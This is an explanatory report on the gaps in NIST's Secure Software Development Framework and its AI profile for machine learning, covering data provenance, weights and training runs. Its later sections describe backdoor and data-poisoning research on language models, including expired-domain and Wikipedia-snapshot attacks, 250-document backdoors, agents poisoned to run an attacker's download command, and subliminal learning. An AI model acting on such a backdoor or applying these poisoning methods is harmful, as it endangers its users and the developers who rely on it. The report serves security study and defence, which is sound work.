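# Why secure software frameworks fall short for machine learning: training data provenance, model versioning, distributed training and adversarial testing

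## What do secure software frameworks check, and how is a machine-learning model made?

A secure software framework is a published set of practices for developing, building and releasing software with fewer security flaws. Software producers use these frameworks to organise their work, and customers use them to specify what they expect of a supplier. A prominent American example is the Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards body.

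People write the code that runs a machine-learning model, but what the model does with an input depends mostly on its weights, a large set of numbers that a computer finds through a long calculation over example data. Practices designed for written code therefore fit some of the work of making a model but have little to do with the rest. Following one ordinary program and one model from start to finish shows where those practices fit.

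NIST published version 1.1 of the SSDF in February 2022 and a supplement for AI models in July 2024. A draft of the next version, *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2* by Booth, Ogata and colleagues (2025), keeps the structure and adds two practices. NIST planned to finish it by the end of March 2026, but its project page, *Secure Software Development Framework SSDF*, still listed version 1.1 as final after an update on 13 April.

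### From commit to release

For example, websites might use a small library to log people in. A visitor who ticks "remember me" receives a token, a long random string that the browser sends on the next visit in place of a password. A developer changes the function that checks tokens so that each token expires after thirty days.

She saves the change to the code repository as a commit, a recorded set of edits with her name and the date. The repository keeps every earlier version, so the team can see who changed which line and restore an earlier one. During code review, a colleague reads the edits before they join the main code and notices that a token with no date would never expire. The flaw is visible in the code, and an automated analysis tool might have caught it too.

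The library imports another library for its cryptography, which imports others in turn. A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of all these components and how they depend on one another. It is mainly useful when somebody finds a flaw in one of them. *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain* (Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024), a Google white paper, gives the example of Log4Shell, a flaw in the Java logging package Log4j that was as many as twelve layers down in the software that used it. A company without an SBOM had to search its software for the package. In July 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA replaced the 2021 guidance on what an SBOM must contain (Help Net Security, *CISA sets a new SBOM baseline*, 2026). The old guidance required only top-level dependencies. The new guidance covers every component at any depth and adds a cryptographic hash for each,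 according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Updates SBOM Minimum Elements, Replacing 2021 NTIA Guidance*.

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint of a file. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns a file of any length into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, changing one letter gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two files that share one. So anyone who has the right hash can check that a download matches the intended file byte for byte.

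In the next step, the build, a server fetches the source code and its dependencies and turns them into a package that other programs can use. An attacker who controls that server can add code that no reviewer sees. One defence is to make the build reproducible, so that anyone who uses the same source, tools and settings gets a bit-for-bit identical package. A second party can then rebuild the library and compare hashes. If the hashes differ, either someone tampered with one of the builds or there was an accidental difference, such as a timestamp or the order in which the server read the files. Much of the work of making builds reproducible goes into removing these accidental differences.

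The team then tests the package by running it. The package must accept a 29-day-old token and reject a 31-day-old token or one with no date. In fuzz testing, a tool feeds the program large amounts of malformed input to find failures that nobody thought to write a test for.

When the tests pass, the team signs the release. A digital signature relies on a private key, which the signer keeps secret, and a public key, which the signer publishes. Software combines the private key with the package's hash to produce the signature, and anyone with the public key can confirm that the owner of the private key signed exactly these bytes. The signature doesn't show that the package is safe. In the SolarWinds attack of 2020, intruders planted a Trojan horse in updates to widely used network software before the company signed them, so the updates went out with a valid signature.

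What a customer would want in such a case is a trustworthy account of how the package came to be. Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, or SLSA, is a graded specification for this. It centres on provenance, a record of where an item came from, who handled it and what was done to it, which for a package means the source, the build process and the inputs. SLSA grades builds as follows:

- Level 0 carries no guarantee at all.
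- At level 1 the producer supplies provenance, but possibly unsigned and easy to forge.
- At level 2 a hosted build service creates and signs the provenance itself, so a forger has to attack the service.
- At level 3 the service also isolates builds from one another and keeps the signing key out of reach of the build steps, so that even someone who controls the build script has great difficulty falsifying the record.

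According to Chaudhuri and colleagues, a bill of materials shows a customer what is in a package, and signed provenance also shows how the producer made it.

Some months later, a user reports that the library accepts tokens dated in the future. The team confirms the report and patches the library by correcting one line, adding a test to catch the error if it recurs, and building and signing a new release. The rebuild takes minutes, and the operators of any website with an up-to-date bill of materials can tell whether they need the new version.

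### The four groups of the SSDF

NIST sorts the practices behind this story into four groups.

"Prepare the Organization" concerns the company more than the code. Managers define security requirements and pass them on to suppliers, assign roles, train staff and choose tools. They also set criteria for security checks, separate the development, build and test environments, and tightly control access to each. Booth and colleagues add two practices, one of which belongs in this group and calls for a plan to improve these measures as new threats appear.

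Under "Protect the Software", producers guard code against theft and tampering. They restrict access to the repository, trace every change to an individual account, and give customers hashes or signatures to check each release. They also archive each release with provenance data for its components, for instance in a bill of materials. Under the draft's other new practice, producers should test updates thoroughly, release them in stages and be able to roll them back.

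"Produce Well-Secured Software" is the longest group. It starts before anyone writes code, with an analysis of how an attacker might approach the design and a design review by someone who did not create the design. It then covers the choice of third-party components, secure coding, compiler settings, review of human-readable code, tests of the running program and safe default settings. NIST wants reviewers to look for backdoors as well as honest mistakes.

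"Respond to Vulnerabilities" is based on the assumption that some flaws will remain in released software. Producers collect reports, rank each flaw by risk, fix it or reduce the harm by other means, and tell customers. They then look for the root cause and search the rest of the code for the same mistake.

NIST describes the SSDF's practices in terms of outcomes and leaves the methods open. It does not intend the practices as a checklist, and the examples under each task are optional. The draft mentions reproducible builds, for instance, only as an example under a task about maintaining tools. Two companies can therefore both follow the SSDF in good faith and offer quite different evidence about the same kind of package.

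### From data to weights

Suppose the company behind the log-in library also wants a model that flags phishing e-mails. Training a large model from scratch is expensive, so the company will probably start from a general language model that another developer has already trained.

Engineers first collect data, in this case a very large amount of text, and copy it into local storage. The raw data is rarely fit for use, so they remove duplicates and low-quality records, reconcile formats, fill gaps from other datasets and sometimes add synthetic examples generated by another model. If the task needs labels, such as "phishing" or "harmless", people or programs add them. Chaudhuri and colleagues call the datasets arguably more important than the source code for the model's architecture (the arrangement of calculations that turns input into output). They also observe that a dataset's contents may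 change as people clean, copy and extend it, without anyone giving the result a new version number.

Training then sets the weights. They usually start out as random numbers, and a loop adjusts them:

1. The program takes a batch, a small sample of the training data.
2. It runs the batch through the model and compares the outputs with the right answers. The loss is a single number for how far off the outputs are.
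3. It computes the gradient, which gives, for every weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly.
4. It moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and starts again with a new batch.

In symbols, the update is

w ← w − η∇L

where w stands for the weights, L for the loss, ∇L for the gradient and η (eta) for the learning rate, a small number that sets the size of the step.

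A model with a single weight, w, can illustrate one training step. It scores how suspicious an e-mail is by multiplying w by x, the number of odd-looking links. Suppose w = 0.5 and the next training example has 2 links and a score of 3 from a human labeller. The model outputs 0.5 × 2 = 1, so the squared-error loss is L = (1 − 3)² = 4. The gradient is 2x(wx − 3) = 2 × 2 × (−2) = −8. With a learning rate of η = 0.05, the new weight is 0.5 − 0.05 × (−8) = 0.9. The model now gives the same e-mail a score of 1.8, and the loss has fallen from 4 to 1.44.

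If the labeller had entered 0 instead of 3, the gradient would have been +4 and the new weight 0.3, so the model would have learned to treat links as less suspicious instead of more. The code is the same in both cases, so reviewing every line of it would not reveal the changed label.

Developers train a language model with the same loop, but it has far more weights, often billions. In this first stage, the model usually learns to predict the next fragment of text, and the loss is large when it gave a low probability to the fragment that actually followed. Developers repeat the update many times and, for large models, split the work across many processors. They usually use training frameworks such as PyTorch, JAX or TensorFlow rather than write the underlying code themselves. These frameworks are ordinary, if complicated, software.

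A long run can crash or go wrong, so the program periodically saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of the weights and usually whatever else it needs to resume, such as the running averages that many update methods keep. Engineers can resume from an earlier checkpoint, perhaps with different settings. Some training libraries also let them feed new data or code into a run in progress. Chaudhuri and colleagues write that training often consists of ad hoc steps that nobody records in one central configuration. The finished weights may therefore come from several partial runs.

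The phishing company downloads the general model and fine-tunes it, continuing its training on a much smaller set of labelled e-mails. Chaudhuri and colleagues use "fine-tuning" only for training that freezes most of the weights and updates those in the last few computations, but many developers also use it for training that may update every weight. Either way, the company can change how a finished model behaves without needing the original training data. To change the log-in library, a software team would normally edit the source code and rebuild.

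Developers evaluate a model both during and after training, usually by measuring it on data held back from training. This guards against overfitting, where a model does very well on its training examples and badly on new ones. People also judge the answers of language models, and their ratings can be used to change the model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a checkpoint's answers to various prompts, and further training shifts the weights towards the kind of answer they preferred. Testing the log-in library, by contrast, does not change the library.

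To release a model, the developer saves the weights to one or more files and often uploads them to a model hub, a public site such as Hugging Face where others download models and datasets. Many developers also quantise the model before release, converting the weights to less precise numbers so that it runs faster and on smaller devices. The quantised version is a new set of files with new hashes.

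### Where the two processes line up

Chaudhuri and colleagues treat training as a kind of build, in which the datasets, training framework and architecture code are the sources and dependencies, and the model is the package. The comparison works well for identifying where an attacker might interfere, because each input and hand-over in one process has a rough counterpart in the other. It works less well for identifying what anyone can check. The log-in package is translated mechanically from source code that a colleague has read, whereas nobody wrote the model's weights and nobody can tell from reading them what the model will do. The table uses the stricter test of what anyone can check.

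| Software stage | Model stage | Is there a counterpart? |
|---|---|---|
| Write and review code | Write and review the architecture and training code | Yes |
| Import libraries | Install a training framework | Yes |
| Import libraries | Start from another developer's model | In part: it is a component, but without readable source |
| None | Collect, filter and label data | No |
| Build the package | Run the training loop | In part: inputs go in and a product comes out, but exact repetition is much harder |
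| None | Save checkpoints and resume from them | No |
| None | Fine-tune, or adjust the weights to human ratings | No |
| Test | Evaluate on held-back examples | In part: a failure does not lead back to a line of code |
| Sign and publish | Sign the weights and upload them to a hub | Yes |
| Patch | Retrain or fine-tune again | In part: there is no single line to correct |

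## Why did these frameworks leave out data, weights and training runs?

NIST's supplement to the SSDF for AI models is a good record of what the SSDF lacked, because NIST tagged every task it had to add. In 2023 the White House instructed NIST, in Executive Order 14110, to write the supplement for generative AI and dual-use foundation models. The order defines a dual-use foundation model as a broadly trained model, with at least tens of billions of parameters, that could seriously threaten security or public health, for example by helping non-experts make biological weapons.

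NIST collected suggestions at a workshop in January 2024 and published *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024) that July. The document keeps all 42 tasks of SSDF version 1.1 and adds six new ones. It attaches notes for AI developers to 32 of the original tasks but not to the other ten. NIST calls an adaptation of the SSDF to one field a community profile, so this document is the AI profile.

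NIST wrote it for organisations that make such models, build products on them or buy those products. That includes the phishing company from the earlier example, because it starts from a general language model. A bank that trains a small fraud detector on its own records is outside this audience, although it faces many of the same risks.

### The six added tasks

The letters in a task's number show its group: PO for "Prepare the Organization", PS for "Protect the Software", PW for "Produce Well-Secured Software" and RV for "Respond to Vulnerabilities". NIST also suggests a priority for each task. High means the task is critically important compared with other tasks, and Medium means it directly supports the security of AI development.

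| Task | What developers should do | Priority |
|---|---|---|
| PO.5.3 | Continuously monitor how software behaves in development environments, to spot suspicious activity | High |
| PS.1.2 | Protect training, testing, fine-tuning and aligning data from unauthorised access and changes | High |
| PS.1.3 | Protect weights and configuration parameters from unauthorised access and changes | High |
| PW.3.1 | Before using data, analyse it for signs of poisoning, bias, homogeneity and tampering | High |
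| PW.3.2 | Track the provenance of data when they know it, and document which data has no known provenance | Medium |
| PW.3.3 | Include adversarial samples in training and testing data | Medium |

Developers use aligning data, such as the human ratings described earlier, to steer a model towards the behaviour they want. Data poisoning means adding or altering training data so that the trained model misbehaves. An adversarial sample is an input deliberately altered to make a model err.

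PS.1.2 and PS.1.3 apply familiar protections to new kinds of file. NIST recommends that developers keep the weights apart from the data and watch both for unexpected changes. For the weights, it also suggests encryption, hashes, digital signatures, approval by more than one person and machines with no network connection. Under an older task about code storage, NIST says people should have only indirect access to weights and developers should consider barring all human access.

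The three PW.3 tasks have no close equivalent in version 1.1 because they deal with what the data contains. For PW.3.1, NIST lists methods such as anomaly detection, filtering and fact-checking, and suggests having a person explore the data. Someone who compared the phishing company's labels with its e-mails might notice the message that scored 0 instead of 3. Under PW.3.3, developers would train and test the filter on scam e-mails reworded to evade it, with controls on how those samples enter the training data.

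PO.5.3 is the least specific to AI. The SSDF already listed monitoring across the development environment as an optional example, and any software company could use it. In the AI profile, NIST made it a separate task and named what to monitor, including weights, training datasets and the interfaces other programs use to reach a model.

NIST gives protecting data a higher priority than knowing where it came from. It also gives little weight to record-keeping after the fact. It recommends that developers document the entire training process, but includes this in the task of archiving each release (PS.3.1), which has Low priority.

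### What NIST concedes

In the AI profile, Booth and colleagues describe AI development as still more of an art than an exact science. They distinguish the code that defines a model's architecture, which suits ordinary version control, from the final weights, which exist only after training and fine-tuning. Developers often cannot track everything that happens during data collection, processing and training. NIST therefore advises them to apply secure practices fully where they can and as far as possible elsewhere, and to document what remains uncovered.

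The phishing company's version of that document might record that the fine-tuning scripts went through code review, that two employees checked the labels, and that nobody at the company knows what text the general model was trained on. This would be useful to a customer, but the document would be a list of gaps, and NIST doesn't limit how many gaps it can contain.

The words "when known" in PW.3.2 have a similar effect. A developer who doesn't know where any of its data came from can complete the task by recording that, though doing so doesn't make the data trustworthy. NIST acknowledges that nobody can verify provenance in every case but argues that tracking the unknown portion still helps security. That seems right, since a team that discovers a poisoned source needs to know which data it can rule out.

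NIST also distinguishes recommendations, which an organisation should follow, from considerations, which it should only think about. Telling customers where the training data came from is a consideration, and so is keeping the data for later reference "if feasible". Yet NIST notes that being able to go back to the training data can help in finding the root cause of a flaw. A developer could follow every recommendation about protecting its data, delete the data after training, and then be unable to investigate when the model misbehaves.

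Some recommendations come without a method. Booth and colleagues warn that some models may be too complex for anyone to inspect thoroughly, but they recommend scanning all AI models for backdoors, hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. This recommendation falls under the code review task, which belongs to a practice on human-readable code, and weights aren't human-readable in any useful sense. NIST was considering a column of examples showing how developers might carry out each task, but published the AI profile without one.

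The AI profile also contains nothing specific about the traffic between processors during training. When developers split a run across many machines, those machines repeatedly exchange gradients or weights, and a false value from one machine can affect the whole model. The closest recommendations are to give each component of a training pipeline only the access it needs and to monitor training activity continuously. A careful team could apply both to its internal network, but none of the profile's tasks covers checking which machine sent a gradient or whether that machine calculated it correctly.

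### Possible reasons for the gaps

NIST gives no reason in these documents for leaving data and weights out of the original SSDF. Any explanation is therefore an inference from what the framework contains and when NIST wrote it.

The most obvious reason is that the SSDF's controls centre on code that people write. The draft of version 1.2 leaves almost all the older tasks unchanged. In it, Booth and colleagues tell producers to protect "all forms of code", which covers source code, executable code and configuration files. One method they suggest is to have the code's owner approve changes by others. The draft treats data mostly as something the finished program will handle. One of its examples is for producers to classify each type of data their software will interact with.

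If this explanation is right, the gaps should involve things that nobody writes as code. Five of the six added tasks do concern data or weights. The exception is PO.5.3, which NIST could have included for ordinary software. The explanation has limits, though, because the SSDF also includes tests of executable files, which work even though few people can read those files. With a model, a tester can't go back to the source code when a test fails.

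The SSDF probably also left out data, weights and training runs because of how NIST assembled it. NIST drew the practices from established guides by organisations such as BSA, OWASP and SAFECode and did not set out to invent new ones, so the SSDF could only be as broad as those guides. For the additions in the AI profile, NIST cites mainly three documents: its own AI Risk Management Framework, OWASP's list of the ten leading vulnerabilities in language-model applications, and its own catalogue of attacks on machine learning. The editions it cites date from 2023 and 2024, after version 1.1 of the SSDF came out. This fits the idea that NIST had less to compile from when it wrote version 1.1, though suitable sources may have existed earlier.

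NIST may also have assumed that a flaw has a specific location and can be patched. Much of the "Respond to Vulnerabilities" group seems to reflect this assumption. For example, NIST suggests that producers' security advisories explain where to get the patch and what it changes. The search for similar mistakes is also practical for the log-in library, because after fixing the function that accepted future-dated tokens, the team can check every other date comparison in the code.

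Suppose instead that the phishing model lets through scams that imitate delivery companies. The cause might be a few hundred bad labels, too few examples of such scams, or something the general model learned before the company downloaded it. There may be no single passage to correct and no obvious pattern to search for. This difficulty shows in the AI profile, where NIST added nothing specific to AI for the three tasks of finding patterns among root causes, searching for similar flaws and changing the development process.

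The SSDF does allow for flaws that can't be traced to a particular piece of code. NIST counts weak settings, mistaken trust and outdated risk analysis as vulnerabilities, alongside coding errors. It also lets producers accept a risk or reduce it by other means when no patch exists. However, most of the SSDF's practical examples concern flaws that can be traced to code.

NIST also seems to have taken rebuilding for granted in the SSDF. If a producer cannot confirm where a ready-made component came from, the SSDF suggests checking its source code and rebuilding it. This takes minutes for the log-in library, but for the general model under the phishing filter it would mean obtaining the original data and paying for the entire training run, and the result would probably still differ slightly. NIST recognised this in the AI profile, which recommends that developers consider the time and expense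 of rebuilding a model when they decide how to respond to a flaw, and that they decide in advance when to stop using a model and when to return to an earlier version.

There is less evidence for this explanation than for the focus on code. NIST never states that builds are cheap, and it tells producers to weigh cost when choosing practices. One of the SSDF's general principles is "shifting left", which means dealing with security as early as possible because later fixes cost more. This suits expensive training particularly well. Correcting a bad label costs almost nothing before training but may require another run afterwards, so developers who followed the principle would check their data first, as NIST concluded when it wrote PW.3.

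The SSDF predates Executive Order 14028 on cybersecurity, so the order cannot explain the framework's original emphasis on code. NIST released a draft of the SSDF in June 2019 and the first version in April 2020. The White House issued the order in May 2021, after the SolarWinds attack, and NIST then used the SSDF to support the order's aims for the software supply chain.

The SolarWinds attack probably influenced version 1.1 of NIST's Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF). NIST held a workshop on Executive Order 14028 in June 2021, received more than 150 position papers and published a new draft in September. That draft added a practice on secure development environments, a task on provenance data for software components and an appendix that linked the SSDF to the order. These additions help against an intruder who tampers with a product before it reaches customers, as happened at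 SolarWinds. They do less against someone who posts false text on a public website that an AI developer later collects, because that person never enters the developer's systems.

Finally, NIST may have regarded data as somebody else's responsibility. Its AI profile covers the cybersecurity of training data but not the rest of data governance, such as deciding what data to acquire, keep and use. NIST also limits both the SSDF and the AI profile to cybersecurity and refers readers elsewhere for privacy, intellectual property and bias.

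Data governance is hard to separate from security in practice. The phishing company's choices of which e-mails to buy and whom to pay for labelling are data-governance decisions, but they also determine how easily an attacker can get bad examples into the training set. NIST also combines the two in PW.3.1, which has developers look for bias as well as poisoning. The scope statement dates from 2024, so it explains the limits of the AI profile better than it explains the omissions of 2020.

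The frameworks left out data, weights and training runs mostly because they focused on written code and drew on existing guides. Their assumptions about patches and rebuilding help explain why developers cannot apply the old tasks to models and expect the same results.

### Are generic practices enough?

One could argue that the gap is small because AI is software. NIST presents the SSDF as suitable for any type of software development, whatever the technology, and says in its AI profile that AI systems face many of the same risks as other digital systems. The profile includes all 42 of the SSDF's original tasks. AI developers still need to patch their servers, review their scripts and protect their passwords, and a new specialist framework could distract them from these basics.

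Several of the original tasks can also be easily extended to machine learning. NIST recommends including weights in secure code storage, though it also gives them a separate task. It extends the task of checking third-party components to cover datasets and existing models. An experienced team might have worked out most of this from version 1.1 by treating each dataset and set of weights as a component.

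When CIS and SAFECode (2026), two organisations that publish security guidance, announced a new edition of their guide based on the SSDF, they emphasised that code written by AI should go through the same testing, review and validation as code written by people. The AI profile treats the two kinds of code alike for the same reason, which is that developers should check all source code before using it. This is sensible, but it applies to programs that AI helps to write and doesn't settle how to secure the data and weights of the AI itself.

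The wrong label illustrates the case for separate AI practices. Suppose the phishing company stores its dataset securely and records a hash of it. If an intruder later changes a 3 to a 0, the hash will no longer match and the company can catch the change. But if a careless or dishonest labeller entered the 0 before the company recorded the hash, the hash will still match. The access controls will also work as intended, and the model will still train on the wrong label.

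Training data is much harder to review than code. A hash can't show whether either one is flawed, which is why teams review code as well as protecting it. A defender of generic practices could fairly argue that data simply needs its own form of review. But a colleague could check the change to the log-in library in a few minutes, while nobody can read all the text used to train a large language model. Even someone who read a single record often couldn't tell how it would affect the weights.

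Generic practices work well for controlling who can access a file or detecting changes to it, and PS.1.2 and PS.1.3 mostly make that explicit. They don't help much with judging whether the file's contents were good in the first place, so PW.3 is the most important addition in the AI profile. It is also the one where developers most need evidence about which methods work.

Even where the generic tasks could be read to cover AI, writing AI-specific versions is useful because the SSDF is meant to give producers and customers a common language. If a contract mentions only the SSDF, a supplier can reasonably report on its code without ever discussing its training data. A customer who cites PW.3.1 can ask about that data specifically.

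### What version 1.2 changes

NIST released the draft of version 1.2 on 17 December 2025, more than a year after the AI profile. NIST could have moved some of the six tasks into the main framework, but the draft contains none of them. Its practice for protecting against tampering still covers only code, while the AI profile extends it to data.

The draft responds to Executive Order 14306 of June 2025, which called for an update on the secure and reliable development and delivery of software. That wording helps explain why its two new practices cover continuous improvement (PO.6) and dependable updates (PS.4).

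None of their seven tasks is specific to AI, though some would help with models. The phishing company could give a retrained filter to a small group of customers first, compare its mistakes with those of the old filter, and return to the old one if the new one performed worse. But NIST wrote the AI profile as a supplement to version 1.1, so the profile has no notes on how to apply PO.6 or PS.4 to a model.

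NIST accepted comments on the draft until the end of January 2026 and asked reviewers whether other changes were necessary, so the final text could differ. In April, NIST still presented the AI profile as a separate document.

Keeping the documents separate has also created a small clash in the numbering. PW.3 originally covered third-party software, but NIST retired the number in 2021 when it merged that practice into PW.4. The AI profile reuses PW.3 for training data, while the draft of version 1.2 still lists it as retired. A supplier that claims to carry out PW.3.1 therefore needs to say which document it is using. In the AI profile, PW.3.1 refers to a search for poisoned data, while in the draft it only points to a task about communicating requirements to suppliers.

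## How can training data of unknown origin harm a model?

An attacker could weaken the phishing filter without breaking into the company that makes it. The company started from a general language model, whose developer trained it on text from the public web, where anyone can publish. If some of that text causes a fault in the model, the copy the company downloads will have the same fault.

Some data poisoning makes a model worse in general or biases its answers, for example towards one brand of car. A backdoor changes the model's behaviour only when the input contains a particular trigger. Suppose an attacker adds a few hundred scam e-mails to an e-mail filter's training set, each labelled "harmless" and with the same odd phrase in the footer. Training lowers the loss by making that phrase count heavily towards "harmless", so the filter then lets through scams that contain it. The filter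 handles other e-mails as well as before, so it still scores well on held-back examples.

Code review can't catch a backdoor learned from data, for the same reason that it couldn't catch the wrong label in the earlier example. Malware scanners don't help either, because they look for harmful code, and this kind of backdoor adds no code to the file. It exists only in the values of the weights. In February 2024, by contrast, researchers disclosed about a hundred models on Hugging Face that ran an attacker's code when loaded, according to *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026). A scanner can look for that code. A later section covers the harder question of whether testing a model can reveal a learned backdoor.

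### How could an outsider get data into a training set?

Much of the early research on poisoning assumed that an attacker could change the training data and studied the effects. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways an outsider could get poisoned data into a training set.

The first attack is split-view poisoning. Because of storage costs, privacy and copyright, many large image datasets are lists of web addresses and captions rather than collections of images. Anyone training on one has to download each image from its original site, sometimes years after the maintainers made the list. By then some of the domains have expired. An attacker can buy one and put a different image at the old address, so the user downloads something the maintainers never saw.

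Carlini and colleagues looked up the prices of expired domains in ten datasets. For about $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or roughly 40,000 of the some 400 million images it lists. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and on the day of its release, domains holding 0.1% of its images had already expired and were on sale for less than $1,000 in total.

The researchers bought six domains from each dataset and logged the requests, without serving any images. In six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. To measure the effect, they swapped 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the total, in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained an image-recognition model on it. In 60% of cases, this made the model put a chosen picture in the wrong category.

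The second attack, frontrunning, works on sites that anyone can edit, such as Wikipedia. AI developers usually train on Wikipedia's official snapshots, which it produces on the 1st and 20th of each month. The snapshot program copies articles in a fixed order at a steady pace, so an attacker can predict when it will reach a given article, usually to within about half an hour, and change the text just beforehand. Volunteers remove most vandalism quickly, but if the program copies the article before they do, the attacker's text stays in the snapshot.

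Carlini and colleagues used 18 months of edit records to estimate that an attacker could get malicious edits into 6.5% of English Wikipedia articles. Estimates for other languages ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%. The researchers made no edits themselves, and expected Wikipedia's limits on rapid editing and bans on abusive users to keep a real attacker well below these figures.

Six of the datasets later added a SHA-256 hash for each image, and the researchers gave the most popular download tool an option to check them. Checking hashes catches swapped images, but it also rejects images that the site has only resized. Three large datasets released after the paper still had no hashes. The researchers advised Wikipedia to copy articles in random order or to hold each snapshot back while volunteers corrected it. When American security agencies warned of both attacks in joint guidance in May 2025, Wikipedia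 was still taking snapshots on a predictable schedule, according to SC Media.

Hashes are no use if the text was already bad when the maintainers collected it. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, considered an attacker who uses software to post comments under ordinary web pages. They estimated the chance that such a comment would end up in a training set by multiplying three probabilities:

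P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(comment survives text extraction) × P(page passes the filters)

= 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

The first figure comes from about 180,000 pages in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers train on. For the other two, the researchers replaced real comments in saved pages with their own text and ran the pages through the tools used to build Dolma 3, an open dataset. The filters removed most pages because of their language, length or general quality. They did not remove pages with planted comments at a significantly higher rate than pages with genuine ones.

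At this rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned pages into the final dataset. An attacker who first picked out the pages with comment sections would need to try only about 6,300, if the same figures held. Both numbers are probably too low for a real attack, because Graf and colleagues posted nothing on live sites and could not see all the defences those sites have against spam. They also tested only one set of filters, and commercial developers may use stricter ones.

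### How many poisoned documents are enough?

The 250-page target comes from an experiment that changed how researchers think about the scale of the problem. Earlier work had measured poisoned text as a percentage of the training data. By that measure, large models looked fairly safe, because even 0.1% of their data is far more text than most attackers could plant.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this view in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights each. Half of the models trained on about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per weight, a common rule of thumb, and the rest on half or twice that amount. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into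 each training set. Each document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The aim was for each model to write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish.

With 100 documents the attack failed. With 250 it worked on models of every size, even though the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The share of the data that this represents is easy to work out:

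- The poisoned documents had 1,680 tokens on average, so 250 of them contained 250 × 1,680 = 420,000 tokens.
- The largest model trained on 13 billion × 20 = 260 billion tokens.
- The poisoned share was therefore 420,000 ÷ 260 billion ≈ 0.0000016, or 0.00016%, which is about one token in 620,000.

For the model with 600 million weights, the same documents made up 0.0035% of the data. The attack worked about equally well on both models, so its success depended on the number of documents rather than their share of the data. Larger models tend to learn more from each example, and Souly and colleagues suggest that this may offset the extra clean text.

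The researchers mainly tested a very narrow behaviour, producing gibberish. They chose it because it is easy to measure in a model that has had no fine-tuning, but an attacker could do little with it beyond making a model useless in certain situations. In smaller experiments, they also taught a model to switch from English to German, and used fine-tuning to teach others to answer harmful requests they would normally refuse. The number of poisoned examples again mattered most, even when the researchers increased the clean fine-tuning examples from 1,000 to 100,000.

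They did not test whether a backdoor from the first stage of training would survive the fine-tuning that developers do before release. In the language experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) therefore treats the result as a sign that poisoning is plausible, but cautions that it doesn't prove 250 documents could make a leading model steal data.

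#### More dangerous behaviour

A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a more realistic attack in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens of web text, then trained them on only clean data to act as agents that operate a computer by typing commands. The poisoned documents looked like ordinary technical writing, such as notes on a software change, and stated that a certain trigger called for a certain command. The command would download and run a script from the attacker's website, so the attacker could change the script long after the model's release.

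One trigger was a file path that included a company's name, which could easily occur on that company's machines. With 0.1% of the data poisoned, the largest agent produced the malicious command for 92.7% of the test requests that contained such a path, compared with 51.9% for the middle model and 13.1% for the smallest. When the trigger was a rare string of characters, the largest agent produced the command for only 10.5% of the requests that contained it. Without a trigger, the agents almost never produced the command, and they did as well as unpoisoned models on standard tests of ability.

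These success rates are generous, because the researchers counted a request as a success if any one of 32 attempts produced the command. They argue that this is fair, since an attacker needs only one success among many users. A bigger reservation is that even at a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the training data contained 500,000 poisoned documents. Graf and colleagues estimate that an attacker who relied on web comments would have to try commenting on more than 350 million pages to get that many included.

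Hu and colleagues also tried 2,500 documents, with the rare string as the trigger. The largest agent produced the command for 1.4% of requests, in a single training run. This was a much weaker effect than the gibberish backdoor's, from ten times as many documents. It suggests that the near-constant number of poisoned documents may hold for simple behaviours, while complicated ones need more. But nobody has tested a small number of documents with the stronger trigger, or any of this on a model of commercial size.

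The evidence also conflicts on whether larger models are more at risk. Graf and colleagues poisoned models of up to 1.3 billion weights with text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault. With 0.1% of the data poisoned, the largest model preferred the attacker's choice 71.5% of the time, compared with 52.5% for a clean model. Fine-tuning on clean conversations shrank this gap from 19 percentage points to 2.6. It generally removed more of the effect from larger models than from smaller ones, whereas in the agent experiment the backdoor was stronger in larger models.

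The form of the poison may be part of the explanation. Graf and colleagues wrote their poison as questions and answers. When Hu and colleagues used sample conversations instead of plain statements, their success rate for the file-path trigger fell from 92.7% to 3.2%. Preferring one company over another is also a different kind of behaviour from responding to a trigger that never appears in the fine-tuning data. Clean fine-tuning removes some kinds of poison, but developers can't count on it.

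### Can harmful data look harmless?

The poisoned documents in these experiments all contained something a reader could object to, such as a false claim, a dangerous command or a page of gibberish, so a perfect filter could have removed them. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported a case, which they called subliminal learning, where the data seemed to contain nothing objectionable.

Developers often use distillation, which trains one model (the student) on the output of another (the teacher). In one experiment, a teacher with a particular preference, such as a love of owls, wrote lists of numbers. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) gives a typical prompt, a request for ten integers from 0 to 99. The researchers filtered out any explicit reference to the animal and trained a student on the remaining numbers. The student came to prefer owls as well.

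Gradient descent may explain the transfer. Suppose the teacher and the student both start with weights w, and a small change d gives the teacher its preference for owls, so that its weights are now w + d. The change slightly affects everything the teacher writes, including its numbers. When the student learns to imitate those numbers, each step of gradient descent tends to move its weights from w towards w + d, so it also picks up some of the preference. Cloud and colleagues proved that this happens under certain conditions if the two models share a starting point, and they found no transfer between models that didn't.

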